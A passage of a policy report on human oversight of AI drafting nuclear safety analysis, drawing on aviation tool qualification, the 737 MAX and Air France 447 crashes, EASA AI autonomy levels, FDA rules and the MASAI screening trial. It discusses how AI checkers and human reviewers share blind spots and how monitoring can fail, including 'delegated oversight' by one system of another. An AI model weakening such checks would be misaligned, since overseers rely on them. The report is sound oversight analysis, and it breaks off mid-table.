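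None of these experiments involved a reactor, so the figures may not carry over to safety analysis. They still make it unreasonable to assume that two AI models are independent. Even models with completely different training would share a mistake if both read a wiring drawing that leaves out a cable. A person walking through the plant might notice the cable.

*Some First Principles* advises users to ask an LLM the same question more than once, and treats agreement between its answers as a reason for greater confidence. Disagreement is a useful warning, but agreement is much weaker evidence because the same flaw in the model can cause the same error in every answer.

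A second AI can still search for gaps, as long as nobody counts it as the independent reviewer. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing the models on a small set of examples with trusted answers to find out which mistakes they share. They got more independent information by mixing leading models with weaker open ones. On one of their two data sets, though, the mixed group's majority vote was less accurate than that of the three leading models (91.5% against 93.3%). For copying errors, an ordinary program that compares each number with the source table may be a better check than a second AI, because it doesn't have to interpret anything.

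### Estimating errors with planted mistakes

After the review, the licensee knows how many errors the reviewers found but not how many they missed. Planted errors show the reviewers' miss rate and can also be used to estimate how many real errors remain in the draft. Programmers planted errors in software in the 1970s, borrowing the idea from an air defence system that used it to keep radar operators alert.

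Reviewers can miss most of the errors planted in a document. *Keep calm and carry on* describes an experiment in which more than 400 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ* read three papers, each with nine major planted errors, and found on average three or fewer per paper. According to *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*, nearly a quarter of the reviewers found one error or none. *The Peer Review Process* reports a 1998 study with eight planted errors in which no reviewer found more than five. Nuclear engineers should do better, because journal reviewers usually work unpaid and in their spare time, but these reviewers were qualified too.

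Suppose, with invented numbers, that a licensee plants 20 errors and the reviewers find 14 of them, or 70%. They also find 21 real errors. If they are equally good at finding both kinds, the draft contained about

21 / 0.70 = 30 real errors

so they missed about 9.

With only 20 planted errors, chance has a large effect on the estimated detection rate. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 85%, which puts the number of missed errors between 4 and 23. The licensee can still use the estimate to decide whether to review the draft again, but it shouldn't report "9 errors remaining" as a measurement.

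Planted errors need to be realistic more than they need to be numerous, because obvious ones make reviewers look better than they are. The licensee could copy mistakes that AI tools have made. Nuclear News reported that Gordian sometimes confused safety limits with operating ranges. *SAFARI* (2026), a test of LLMs on hazard analysis for cars, found that they often left out important context, such as a bend or a slippery road, and misjudged whether a driver could avoid the danger. In a reactor analysis, the licensee could delete "with one backup pump out for maintenance" or overstate the time the crew has to act.

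It also helps to count different kinds of error separately. Suppose the 20 planted errors were 10 wrong figures, of which reviewers found 9, and 10 omissions, of which they found 5. If the 21 real errors they found were 9 wrong figures and 12 omissions, the estimate becomes

9 / 0.9 + 12 / 0.5 = 10 + 24 = 34

The reviewers missed 13 errors, 12 of them omissions. Checking the figures again would do little good, so the licensee should send the reviewers back to the hazard list instead.

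One person should keep a sealed list of the planted errors and remove them all afterwards. A second person should confirm that none remain.

### Estimating errors with two reviewers

A licensee can make a second estimate without planting anything if two people review the same draft separately. Biologists use this method to count animals. They mark and release some, then see how many in the next catch have marks.

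Suppose the first reviewer finds 24 errors, the second finds 20, and 16 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 16 of the first one's 24, or two-thirds. If she finds two-thirds of all errors, her 20 are two-thirds of the total:

24 × 20 / 16 = 30

Together they found 24 + 20 − 16 = 28 different errors, so they missed about 2.

*Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) tested six versions of this method on simulated software inspections. Chapman's version, which corrects for small samples, did best and led to better decisions than never inspecting a document a second time. For the numbers above, it gives 29.9, practically the same answer. The paper also cites a literature review in which software inspections found only 57% of defects on average, so a second inspection will often be worth considering.

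The method assumes that the reviewers work independently. If both rely on the same AI, they will tend to find the errors it draws attention to and miss the ones it obscures. Suppose the draft contains 40 errors, of which the first reviewer finds 60% and the second 50%. Independent reviewers would have about 12 errors in common, and the formula would give 24 × 20 / 12 = 40. If their shared reliance on the AI raises the overlap to 16, the estimate falls to 30. The reviewers have then found 28 different errors between them, so the licensee believes that 2 are left when there are 12.

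Hard-to-find errors have the same effect even without AI, because both reviewers are likely to miss them. If the reviewers specialise, one checking the physics and the other the wiring, they find fewer of the same errors and the estimate can come out too high. A licensee should therefore make a second estimate by inserting known errors and counting how many the reviewers find. If the two estimates disagree, it should assume the higher number of missed errors until it knows why.

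### How many hours a page

The U.S. Department of Energy compared Gordian's one day with four to six weeks for "a team of people". It didn't give the team's size. If there were four people working 40-hour weeks, the labour was

4 × 4 × 40 = 640 hours, to 4 × 6 × 40 = 960 hours

This is about 3.1 to 4.6 hours a page over 208 pages. An AI draft saves labour only if reviewing it, including settling disagreements, takes less time than that. The earlier estimate, for two engineers, was 1.9 hours a page, so anyone who quotes a saving should first find out how many people the old method needed.

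Whether a review stays below the limit depends on the sorting in step 1. Suppose a high-class page takes 10 hours because the reviewer judges first, and any other page takes 1 hour.

| High-class pages | Total review time | Hours per page | Compared with 640–960 hours by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 478 hours | 2.3 | Saves 162 to 482 hours |
| 60 | 748 hours | 3.6 | Between a loss of 108 and a saving of 212 hours |
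| 90 | 1,018 hours | 4.9 | Loses 58 to 378 hours |

This gives a manager who wants savings a reason to move pages out of the high class, so someone outside the project should approve the sorting.

A licensee can treat parts of the document differently. *Some First Principles* advises against using LLM output when checking it takes as much effort as doing the work. If an engineer could write a high-class page in 8 hours but would need 10 to review an AI version, she should write it herself and leave the other pages to the AI.

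Jackson Harter of Idaho National Laboratory told Cowboy State Daily that spending less time on drafting leaves more time to develop and test safety measures. Siddique fears that managers will instead see fast drafts and shorten the schedule, notice no loss of quality because the missing hazards are invisible, and shorten it again. To get the result Harter describes, a licensee could set minimum review hours before it sees how fast the tool is.

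### The months after adoption

Success in the first month may not last. According to FedScoop, the NRC's chief AI officer, Caroline Carusone, told an agency workshop that in a year's time she hopes to hear that there is less administrative work and that reviewers find information faster, with no loss of quality or independence. Speed is easy to measure, but an organisation that measured only speed could lose quality without noticing.

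Stein suggests tracking how often reviewers accept or change the AI's output. In an invented example, reviewers change 18 of every 100 AI findings in the first month and 4 of every 100 a year later. The tool may have improved, or the reviewers may be checking less carefully. Repeated blind tests with planted errors can help show which. If reviewers still find about 70% of the planted errors, the tool has probably improved. A fall to 45% would suggest less careful checking.

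People also need practice without AI. The licensee could have engineers write and review a tenth of each document by hand, which would take 64 to 96 hours for the 208 pages. They can do this only if the licensee keeps the underlying data, the older analysis software and the manual procedures usable.

Audits should cover the whole process as well as the AI's output. Stein wants auditors to check whether disagreement records have substance, whether the manual exercises take place and whether responsibility works as the organisation intended. An auditor could pick ten signed pages and ask each signatory to explain the reasoning without opening the tool.

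Stein gives no rule for withdrawing a tool, but a licensee should write one before it depends on the savings. It might stop using AI for high-class pages if reviewers find fewer than 12 of 20 planted errors in two tests in a row. Reviewers who catch 70% of errors on average would fail a single test by bad luck about 11% of the time, but two in a row only about 1% of the time. The second test should follow within days, because waiting three months would leave weak reviewers in place. Even then, reviewers whose true rate had fallen to 50% would pass at least one of the two tests 44% of the time, so the licensee should also look at the trend over several tests.

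Other events should trigger an immediate pause, such as an untested version of the model, missing records, or a real error in a safety limit that every reviewer missed. The rule should also cover documents already approved. If the reviewers passed a test in January and failed in July, they may have been missing errors for months, and the licensee should review the high-class pages from that period again.

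## How aviation assigns responsibility for design, tools and flight

Aviation regulators have long had rules for when a company may rely on a software tool without checking its output. A nuclear licensee faces much the same question about a draft written by AI. The aviation rules are part of a system that assigns responsibility separately for flying an aircraft, approving its design and verifying its software.

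### The pilot in command

Under section 91.3 of the US aviation regulations, the pilot in command is directly responsible for the operation of the aircraft and has final authority over it. In an emergency, the pilot may break the operating rules as far as the emergency requires, and must explain in writing only if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asks. International rules are similar. A reactor crew has a comparable power, but a senior operator must first approve its use.

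The pilot has final authority but doesn't approve everything the aircraft does. Autopilots make thousands of small corrections, and the flight computers of a modern Airbus normally prevent the pilot from stalling it. The pilot's control therefore depends on how engineers designed these systems and how the manuals describe them.

### Who approves a design

The manufacturer must show that its design meets the safety rules, and the FAA decides whether it does. The FAA has too few engineers to make all of these decisions, so the law lets it authorise private engineers to make some of them. Many of these engineers work for the manufacturer, such as Boeing, while acting on the FAA's behalf. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approves whole design organisations. Their own verification engineers check the evidence, and EASA decides how much to examine itself.

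Engineers classify each possible failure by its worst effect. On an airliner, a catastrophic failure must be expected no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause it. EASA explains in its 2024 guidance on machine learning that safety assessments treat only hardware as failing at random, because software doesn't wear out. Regulators instead specify how carefully people must develop and check software.

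The usual standard is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011. As the possible harm increases, it sets more objectives and requires independence for more of them, meaning that someone other than the author does the check.

| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that require independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
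| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

Level A has only two more objectives than level B, but it requires independent checks for 12 more objectives. The extra protection for the most dangerous software therefore comes largely from having another person check it. DO-178C also allows a tool to do the independent check instead of a person, so it needs a rule for deciding which tools can be trusted to do this.

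### How a tool earns trust

*Tool qualification* means showing that a tool is dependable enough for a particular use. DO-178C specifies when a tool needs qualification, and a companion standard, DO-330, sets out how to do it.

1. *Ask whether the tool replaces, reduces or automates something the standard requires.* If it doesn't, no qualification is necessary.
2. *Ask whether anyone verifies the output.* If people check it as thoroughly as the standard would otherwise require, the tool needs no qualification, however unreliable it is.
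3. *Work out what harm an error in the tool could do.* A tool that writes code can add a mistake to the aircraft, while a tool that only checks code can fail to notice one.
4. *Look up the qualification level.* It runs from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5.
5. *Meet DO-330's objectives for that level.* The result covers one version of the tool in one use, and the company has to reassess it if either changes.

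| What the tool does | Example | For level A software | For level C software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produces part of the flight software | A program that turns diagrams into code | TQL-1 | TQL-3 |
| Checks the software, with a result that justifies skipping some other activity | An analyser that rules out certain errors, so the team drops the tests for them | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| Only checks the software | A program that records which lines of code the tests have run | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

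At TQL-5, the user writes down what the tool must do and tests that it does so in its operating environment. At TQL-1, the toolmaker must develop the tool about as carefully as level A flight software, with written requirements, code that reviewers can trace to those requirements, and thorough tests.

### If the tool is an LLM

DO-178C covers software, and other standards cover the safety analysis of an aircraft, so these levels don't strictly apply to an LLM that drafts such an analysis. But EASA (2026) states the same principle for AI tools in general, in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. A tool may not need qualification if people fully and independently verify its output. If they rely on the output in a safety-related activity without that verification, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

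Applied by analogy to the analysis of a catastrophic failure, DO-178C would give these results:

| Use of the LLM | What people do | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts the analysis | Engineers independently verify all of it | None |
| Drafts the analysis | Engineers check a sample | TQL-1 |
| Looks for gaps in an analysis that engineers wrote | All the required checks go ahead anyway | None |
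| Performs one of the required checks | All the other checks go ahead | TQL-5 |
| Performs a required check | The company drops another check if the LLM finds nothing | TQL-4 |

The strictest level is appropriate for an unverified draft because the analysis determines how carefully people check everything else. If the LLM labels a catastrophic failure as major, the software drops from level A to level C, and only 5 objectives need an independent check instead of 30.

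No current LLM could plausibly reach TQL-1. Its developer would need to trace the model's behaviour to written requirements, but that behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training. The previous edition of the standard, DO-178B, allowed qualification only for tools that always gave the same output for the same input. The FAA says on its machine learning page, *Technical Discipline*, that assuring such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

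A company that wants an LLM to draft its analysis therefore has to verify the whole draft and check for omissions. To find omissions, the verifier needs her own list of failures, as in the nuclear procedure. It might be possible to qualify an LLM as a TQL-5 checker for a narrow job, such as comparing numbers with a source table, but an ordinary program would be easier to qualify.

The rule's weakness is that it gives human verification full credit without requiring anyone to show what share of errors the verifiers catch, even though a toolmaker has to produce evidence that its tool works. This mattered less when tools made few mistakes and those were easy to recognise. With fluent AI drafts, a regulator could reasonably ask how many planted errors the verifiers caught in a test before accepting that they have verified the output.

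Developers are already working on AI tools for aviation certification. *AI aided Document Framework for Certification of Novel Aircraft Propulsion Systems* (Stoppa, 2025) proposes using AI to help with certification documents, and a tool that assists certification engineers was a finalist in an EASA competition in September. According to Urban Air Mobility News, the FAA planned in 2024 to tell applicants that they should disclose any use of AI in developing documents. EASA has a separate project on trustworthy AI tools, part of a programme that runs to 2027, according to slides by its representative in Southeast Asia (Waller, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*).

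### The 737 MAX: an assumption nobody checked

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On each flight, a flight control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of one faulty sensor.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to lift the nose when the aircraft was already flying nose-high. MCAS compensated by tilting the horizontal tail. It relied on one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing originally designed MCAS to tilt the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time, but later raised this to 2.5 degrees for low speeds. If the pilot corrected the tilt, MCAS could act again five seconds later.

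In its safety analysis, Boeing classed an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major, not catastrophic. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and begin to correct it within about three seconds. MCAS could tilt the tail by about 0.8 degrees in that time, and by the full 2.5 degrees in ten seconds.

The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption by moving the tail in a simulator, without simulating the sensor failure that could cause the movement. On the accident flights, the faulty sensor also set off a shaking control column and warnings that the speed and altitude readings disagreed, and the pilots had to recognise the tail movement amid these alerts. A congressional investigation later found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the outcome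 catastrophic. Boeing had not told the FAA about this result.

Boeing had also asked the FAA to let it leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA officials who agreed didn't know about the more powerful version. The captain of the Indonesian flight therefore had final authority over an aircraft whose manual did not explain MCAS. The day before the Indonesian crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft, switched off the electric motor that moves the tail, and landed safely. The next day's crew never identified the problem. The Ethiopian crew, flying after Boeing had disclosed MCAS, did switch off the motor, but they were going too fast to move the tail back by hand. They turned the motor on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down for the last time.

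The FAA missed the bad assumption partly because it had handed much of the certification work to Boeing. By November 2016, according to the Department of Transportation's inspector general, the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing's authorised staff. An international panel of regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's certification work was adequate. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised staff who replied said they felt undue pressure.

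Delegation can work, since an engineer inside the company often knows the design best. But here the FAA relied on Boeing's analysis, which depended on the pilots, who relied on a manual from which Boeing had removed the relevant facts. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to avoid prosecution for deceiving the FAA. Prosecutors charged only one individual, a former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him.

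### Reforms, and pressure in the other direction

Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare both sensors and to act only once each time the nose rises too far. Pilots can now always overcome it with the control column, and they train in a simulator for a malfunction.

A US law of December 2020 requires the FAA to approve the individual employees who act for it and bars manufacturers from pressuring them. It also bars the FAA from delegating findings on critical design features until the agency has reviewed the assumptions about how people will respond. This last rule directly addresses the mistaken three-second assumption. A nuclear regulator could adopt a similar rule for AI-drafted analysis and examine every assumption about operators itself, even if others check the rest.

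The FAA has since given some work back to Boeing. From late September 2025, it let the company issue final airworthiness certificates for some new aircraft in alternate weeks. These certificates cover individual aircraft, not designs. In Congress, the Aviation Innovation and Global Competitiveness Act would speed up the approval of air taxis that take off vertically. Holland & Knight (2026) report that the bill has support from both parties and would require the FAA to publish guidance on delegation for these aircraft. Clear guidance could help, but old assumptions about pilots are least reliable for novel aircraft.

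### Air France 447: control handed back in an instant

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic with 228 people on board. The French investigation bureau, the BEA, reconstructed the last minutes from the flight recorders.

| Time (UTC) | Since disconnection | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| About 02:02 | 8 minutes before | The captain left for a routine rest, with two co-pilots at the controls |
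| 02:10:05 | 0 | Ice crystals had blocked the speed probes. The autopilot disconnected and a co-pilot took control |
| 02:10:51 | 46 seconds | After the co-pilot had pulled the nose up and climbed steeply, the stall warning began to sound continuously |
| 02:11:42 | 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returned. The aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| 02:14:28 | 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hit the sea |

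The aircraft was still flyable when the autopilot disconnected. The speed readings were wrong for about a minute at most, and holding the nose angle and engine power steady would have been enough to keep it flying safely. But the loss of reliable speeds also switched off the computers' stall protection, so the pilots had less margin for error than they were used to.

The stall warning then misled the crew. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the software treated the wing-angle readings as invalid and silenced the warning, although the aircraft was still stalled. When the co-pilot later lowered the nose, correctly, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. The BEA found that the crew never identified the stall, and that neither co-pilot had trained for unreliable speed readings or manual flying at high altitude.

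The co-pilot reacted almost at once, so an analysis of response time alone would have rated the handover a success. He had authority, working controls and more than four minutes, but he didn't understand what was happening. An assessor who reads that a crew "will take over within three seconds" should ask what the crew will know by then, and test the handover with the confusing alarms that a real failure would bring. Regulators have since required more training in stalls and loss of control, which helps with this kind of surprise but can't cover every combination of failures.

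### EASA's levels of AI

EASA classifies AI by how much authority the person keeps, meaning the ability to decide without the other party's approval. Its 2024 guidance defines six levels, and the agency has since added a level 0 for AI that gathers and analyses information without interacting directly with a user.

| Level | What the AI does | The person's authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Organises or predicts information | Full | Predicts how fast an aircraft will climb |
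| 1B | Helps the person choose | Full | Suggests a radio frequency |
| 2A | Acts automatically, and the person can check and override every decision | Full | Lands the aircraft unless the pilot breaks off |
| 2B | Takes some decisions itself and shares tasks with the person | Partial | A virtual co-pilot |
| 3A | Decides and acts, and the person steps in after an alert | Limited | A drone fleet with one supervisor |
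| 3B | Decides and acts with nobody overseeing it | None | A drone that flies unsupervised |

A company has to classify the system by the highest level it can reach, and choose the higher level if in doubt. It therefore can't call a virtual co-pilot an "assistant" just because the system spends most of the flight only giving advice.

At EASA's levels 1 and 2, the person stays accountable, as pilots are now. That is reasonable at 2A but harder to defend at 2B, where the pilot has only partial authority and still answers for everything. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed that responsibility should not exceed authority. EASA would presumably answer that the pilot can still intervene in every action, but after Air France 447, that ability doesn't prove much by itself. EASA says it will have to reconsider who is accountable at level 3.

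For now, severity limits matter more than the AI levels. Under its 2024 guidance, EASA will initially accept no machine learning in level A or B software, which broadly keeps it out of functions whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. In October 2024, EASA was aiming to introduce level 2 AI around 2035 and did not expect autonomous systems in commercial aviation until after 2050.

Planning for level 3 has nevertheless begun. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft third edition of the guidance that covers operations where the person is remote or absent. Comments closed on 12 August. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog essay on the draft's opening chapters, EASA describes two ways to oversee such a system. In *remote oversight*, a person intervenes when the system raises an alert. In *delegated oversight*, an independent system monitors it in place of a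 person.

The essay reports that EASA intends for both to satisfy the EU AI Act's requirement for human oversight. Delegated oversight doesn't seem to be human oversight in the ordinary sense, because no human is watching. People could still have meaningful control through design, as they do over a reactor's automatic shutdown, but only if engineers understand the overseeing system and can show that it won't miss the same problems as the system it oversees.

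The binding rules are at an earlier stage. EASA proposed its first set in November 2025, covering assurance, human factors and ethics for levels 1 and 2. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that comments closed in March and that EASA has not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation. In the September conference paper, EASA says placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the person's role is realistic when things go wrong.

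### The FAA's roadmap

The FAA's 2024 roadmap covers levels in less detail but assigns responsibility more firmly. It makes the system designer and AI developer, "not the AI itself", responsible for meeting safety requirements, as quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*. The FAA also wants separate methods for *learned* AI, which stays fixed once in service, and *learning* AI, which keeps changing. A learning system could drift from the behaviour engineers tested, so its initial approval might be weak evidence of the aircraft's safety a year later.

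The FAA's roadmap also tells developers not to describe AI as if it were a person. Halldale's *Sorry Siri, Apologies Alexa, You Cannot Be a Virtual Co-Pilot* quotes its warning that human names can "obscure the clear delineation of responsibility". EASA, by contrast, uses the term "human-AI teaming" and gives a virtual co-pilot as an example, although it adds that AI has no real awareness of a situation. The FAA's position is stronger. A human co-pilot can lose their licence, so calling software a co-pilot may lead people to think that somebody else in the cockpit is answerable.

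The roadmap's first principle is to work within existing aviation safety requirements, even though the FAA accepts that traditional assurance methods won't work for machine learning. These positions are compatible if the required level of safety stays the same and only the evidence changes. But nobody has yet settled what that evidence should be for the most critical functions.

### Flying with fewer pilots

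Airliner manufacturers have proposed *extended minimum crew operations*, in which one pilot flies alone during the cruise while the other rests, and single-pilot operations, in which one pilot does the whole flight. EASA had studied both since 2021. In June 2025, it concluded that with current cockpits, "an equivalent level of safety" to two-pilot operations "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated", as AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports.

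The supporting risk assessment came from Dutch and German aerospace researchers (Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *eMCO-SiPO D-9 Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs*). The pilots' federation IFALPA lists the main dangers as workload, errors that nobody catches, incapacitation, fatigue and security, and doubts that anyone could ever reduce them enough. IFALPA has an interest in protecting pilots' jobs, but the risk of incapacitation alone shows how much a pilot's replacement would have to do.

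Aviation doctors have long used a "1% rule", under which an airline pilot's risk of sudden incapacitation should be no more than about 1% a year. Spread over 8,760 hours, that is roughly one in a million per hour. The rule assumes that a tenth of flight time is critical, and that the other pilot would fail to take over in time in one case out of 100:

0.000001 × 0.1 × 0.01 = one in a billion per hour

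This matches the limit for catastrophic failures. If the only pilot on board collapsed, automation would have to land the aircraft safely in 999 of every 1,000 cases to meet that limit. Some small aircraft already have automatic emergency landing systems, but none has handled enough real emergencies to demonstrate that reliability.

The requirement is easier to meet when a second pilot is resting on board, but that pilot still needs time to reach the cockpit and understand the situation. The captain of Air France 447 took 97 seconds to get there, and the aircraft was already falling when he arrived.

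A second pilot doesn't guarantee that errors are caught either. That flight had two at the controls, and pairs in Skitka's simulator missed as many events as individuals did. But EASA asked those who wanted to remove one pilot to show that the result would be as safe, and they couldn't. Before it reconsiders, it wants cockpits that can manage workload, monitor the pilot's health and detect security threats, according to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*. The Department of Energy's slide on 5% human intervention included no comparable test, and a nuclear regulator could set one before any plant reduces its crew.

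## How medicine, road transport and engineering assign responsibility

Some other fields have reduced people's tasks further than airlines have. Each has had to settle who signs for a decision, what that person must do first, whether they can refuse, and who is liable if it causes harm.

### Advice that a clinician can check

In the US, a licensed clinician is normally responsible for a diagnosis or prescription even if software suggested it, and may reject the suggestion. A patient who is harmed can sue the clinician or hospital for negligence, and can sometimes sue the software's maker.

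The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes less interest in software that clinicians can check for themselves. Under a 2016 law, such software is not a medical device, and so escapes the rules for devices, if it meets four conditions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's latest reading of them, issued on 29 January to replace a version just over three weeks old. The software must:

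- not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart trace
- work from medical information such as patient records, single test results and published studies
- support a professional's judgement without replacing or directing it
- enable the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The FDA recommends that developers meet the last condition by explaining in plain language how they built and tested the software and what data they used. The output should show the relevant facts about the patient and flag any that are missing or corrupted. Someone buying a tool to draft nuclear safety analysis could reasonably ask for the same things.

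FDA also considers time, which Article 14 of the EU AI Act leaves out. It holds that software for an urgent, critical decision fails the last condition, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the reasoning. For example, FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against a program that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same program predicts trouble in the next 24 hours, FDA regulates it as a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still hasn't defined "time critical".

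It makes sense for the government to check a machine more closely before use if its users can't check it themselves. But FDA assesses only whether the software lets clinicians check its advice, which they may not do. FDA cites automation bias as a reason for the rule, yet says only that developers may need usability tests "in some cases". Even the AI-trained physicians in Qazi's trial did worse when the advice contained errors. A program can therefore avoid regulation because clinicians could catch its mistakes, even if no one has measured whether they do.

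### One radiologist instead of two

Software that reads medical images always counts as a medical device in the US. MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening, provides the best evidence on the effects of replacing some human checking with such software.

Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in the Swedish programme. In MASAI, a computer randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to that arrangement or to one in which AI decided how many radiologists would look. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe the procedure:

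1. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of examinations received each score.
2. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.
3. For scores of 8 to 10, the AI also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologist first read the images without the marks.
4. Radiologists decided whom to recall for more tests. For the riskiest 1%, their instructions were to recall the woman unless the alarm was obviously false.

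If nine in ten women need one reading and the tenth needs two, the average is 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, a cut of 45%. The actual cut was 44%.

The trial's main measure of safety was the number of *interval cancers*, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due, or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results, which the table combines with earlier figures.

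| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had decided beforehand to accept at most 20% more interval cancers with AI. They found 12% fewer, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the result was narrowly within that limit. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported fewer missed cancers, but that claim is too strong, because a 12% difference could easily be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that the share of cancers caught rose, though some of the extra cancers had not spread into surrounding tissue, and a few of those might never have caused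 harm.

A radiologist read every mammogram and could disagree with the AI. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. The AI assigned some women one reader instead of two, and nobody approved the individual assignments. People controlled these assignments in advance by choosing the threshold and testing it.

MASAI is weak evidence that a second checker is unnecessary in nuclear work, because the second radiologist in this programme could see the first one's conclusion. The AI arrangement therefore removed a second look that was not independent verification. Screening also provides feedback that safety analysis lacks. Missed cancers began to show within two years, and MASAI included enough women to count them.

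*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, AI reading alone found about as many cancers as two radiologists (ratio 0.98, confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04). Radiologists also read the same images, so no woman in the trial depended on the AI alone. Jessie Gommers, the lead author of MASAI, concludes more modestly in AJMC that that trial's results potentially justify using AI to relieve radiologists' workloads. Many Swedish regions have begun to do so, according to Lund University.

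If screening misses a cancer, a Swedish patient can claim from a national patient insurance scheme without proving that anyone was at fault. This makes compensation easier, but the payment does not show whether the radiologist, the threshold or the software was to blame.

### The person who releases each batch of medicine

EU law has an unusually strict human-in-the-loop requirement for making medicines. No batch may go on sale until a *Qualified Person* has certified that the manufacturer made and tested it in accordance with the law and the product's authorisation. A Qualified Person needs a relevant university education and practical experience in testing medicines. They may rely on colleagues' tests and audits, but nobody else can certify the batch.

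National authorities can discipline a Qualified Person who fails in these duties, but a patient hurt by a bad batch would normally claim against the manufacturer. The EU's revised product liability rules, which apply to products sold from December 2026, explicitly count software as a product. Mondaq's *A New Regulatory Landscape For Veterinary Manufacturers* lists certification by a Qualified Person among the rules that have applied to animal medicines since July.

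A batch may contain a million tablets, and the Qualified Person doesn't look at each one, so their signature is only as reliable as the process behind it, which increasingly includes AI. In July 2025, European and international inspectors proposed rules for this in *Annex 22*, a draft addition to the good manufacturing practice standards of PIC/S, a cooperation scheme for medicines inspectorates. The draft covers *critical* uses of AI, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Under the draft, a model in critical use should not keep learning after testing and should always give the same output for the same input, so generative AI and LLMs should not be used. In other work, qualified staff must make sure that the output is suitable.

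If nuclear regulators adopted the same rule, an LLM could help with searches and formatting but could not write the argument that two pumps are independent. That would be stricter than aviation's rule, which allows an LLM to draft anything that people then fully verify.

The draft also requires checks on how well the verifiers do their job, which the aviation rules do not. If a manufacturer tests a model less thoroughly because a person makes the final decision, it must monitor that person's training and consistency "like any other manual process". It must also keep records of the reviews and, in some cases, have someone check every output. The draft separately requires the model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the manufacturer has to measure how well people did the work before.

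Checking every output may still not be enough. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a client whose AI tool rated the seriousness of manufacturing problems. Staff approved each rating, and each looked reasonable. When Bhandari and the client compared several months of ratings by site, they noticed that none of one site's problems had been rated high-risk. The tool had learned from a factory making sterile products, but this site did packaging. When words such as "sterile" were missing, the tool rated the problem low or medium, even in some cases that should have been rated high.

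This is one consultant's account, but the lesson also applies to AI-drafted safety analysis. Reviewers should compare many findings at once, because if a tool rates every electrical fault at one plant as minor, each rating may look reasonable on its own.

The final version of Annex 22 may not keep the ban on generative AI. The draft drew about 1,300 comments, which the European Medicines Agency (EMA) says suggested support for allowing generative AI. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* describes a workshop held on 30 June and 1 July 2026 to consider what safeguards might make that possible. One question for the experts was whether, for some critical decisions, no combination of safeguards and human oversight would be enough. Annex 22 remains a draft, and minutes from EMA (2026) give early 2027 as the planned publication date.

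### Tempe: 5.6 seconds

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car driven by Uber's software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary, which made her a human on the loop. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the seconds before the crash from the car's records.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
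|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detected Herzberg, and the software classed her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The software switched between "vehicle" and "other" |
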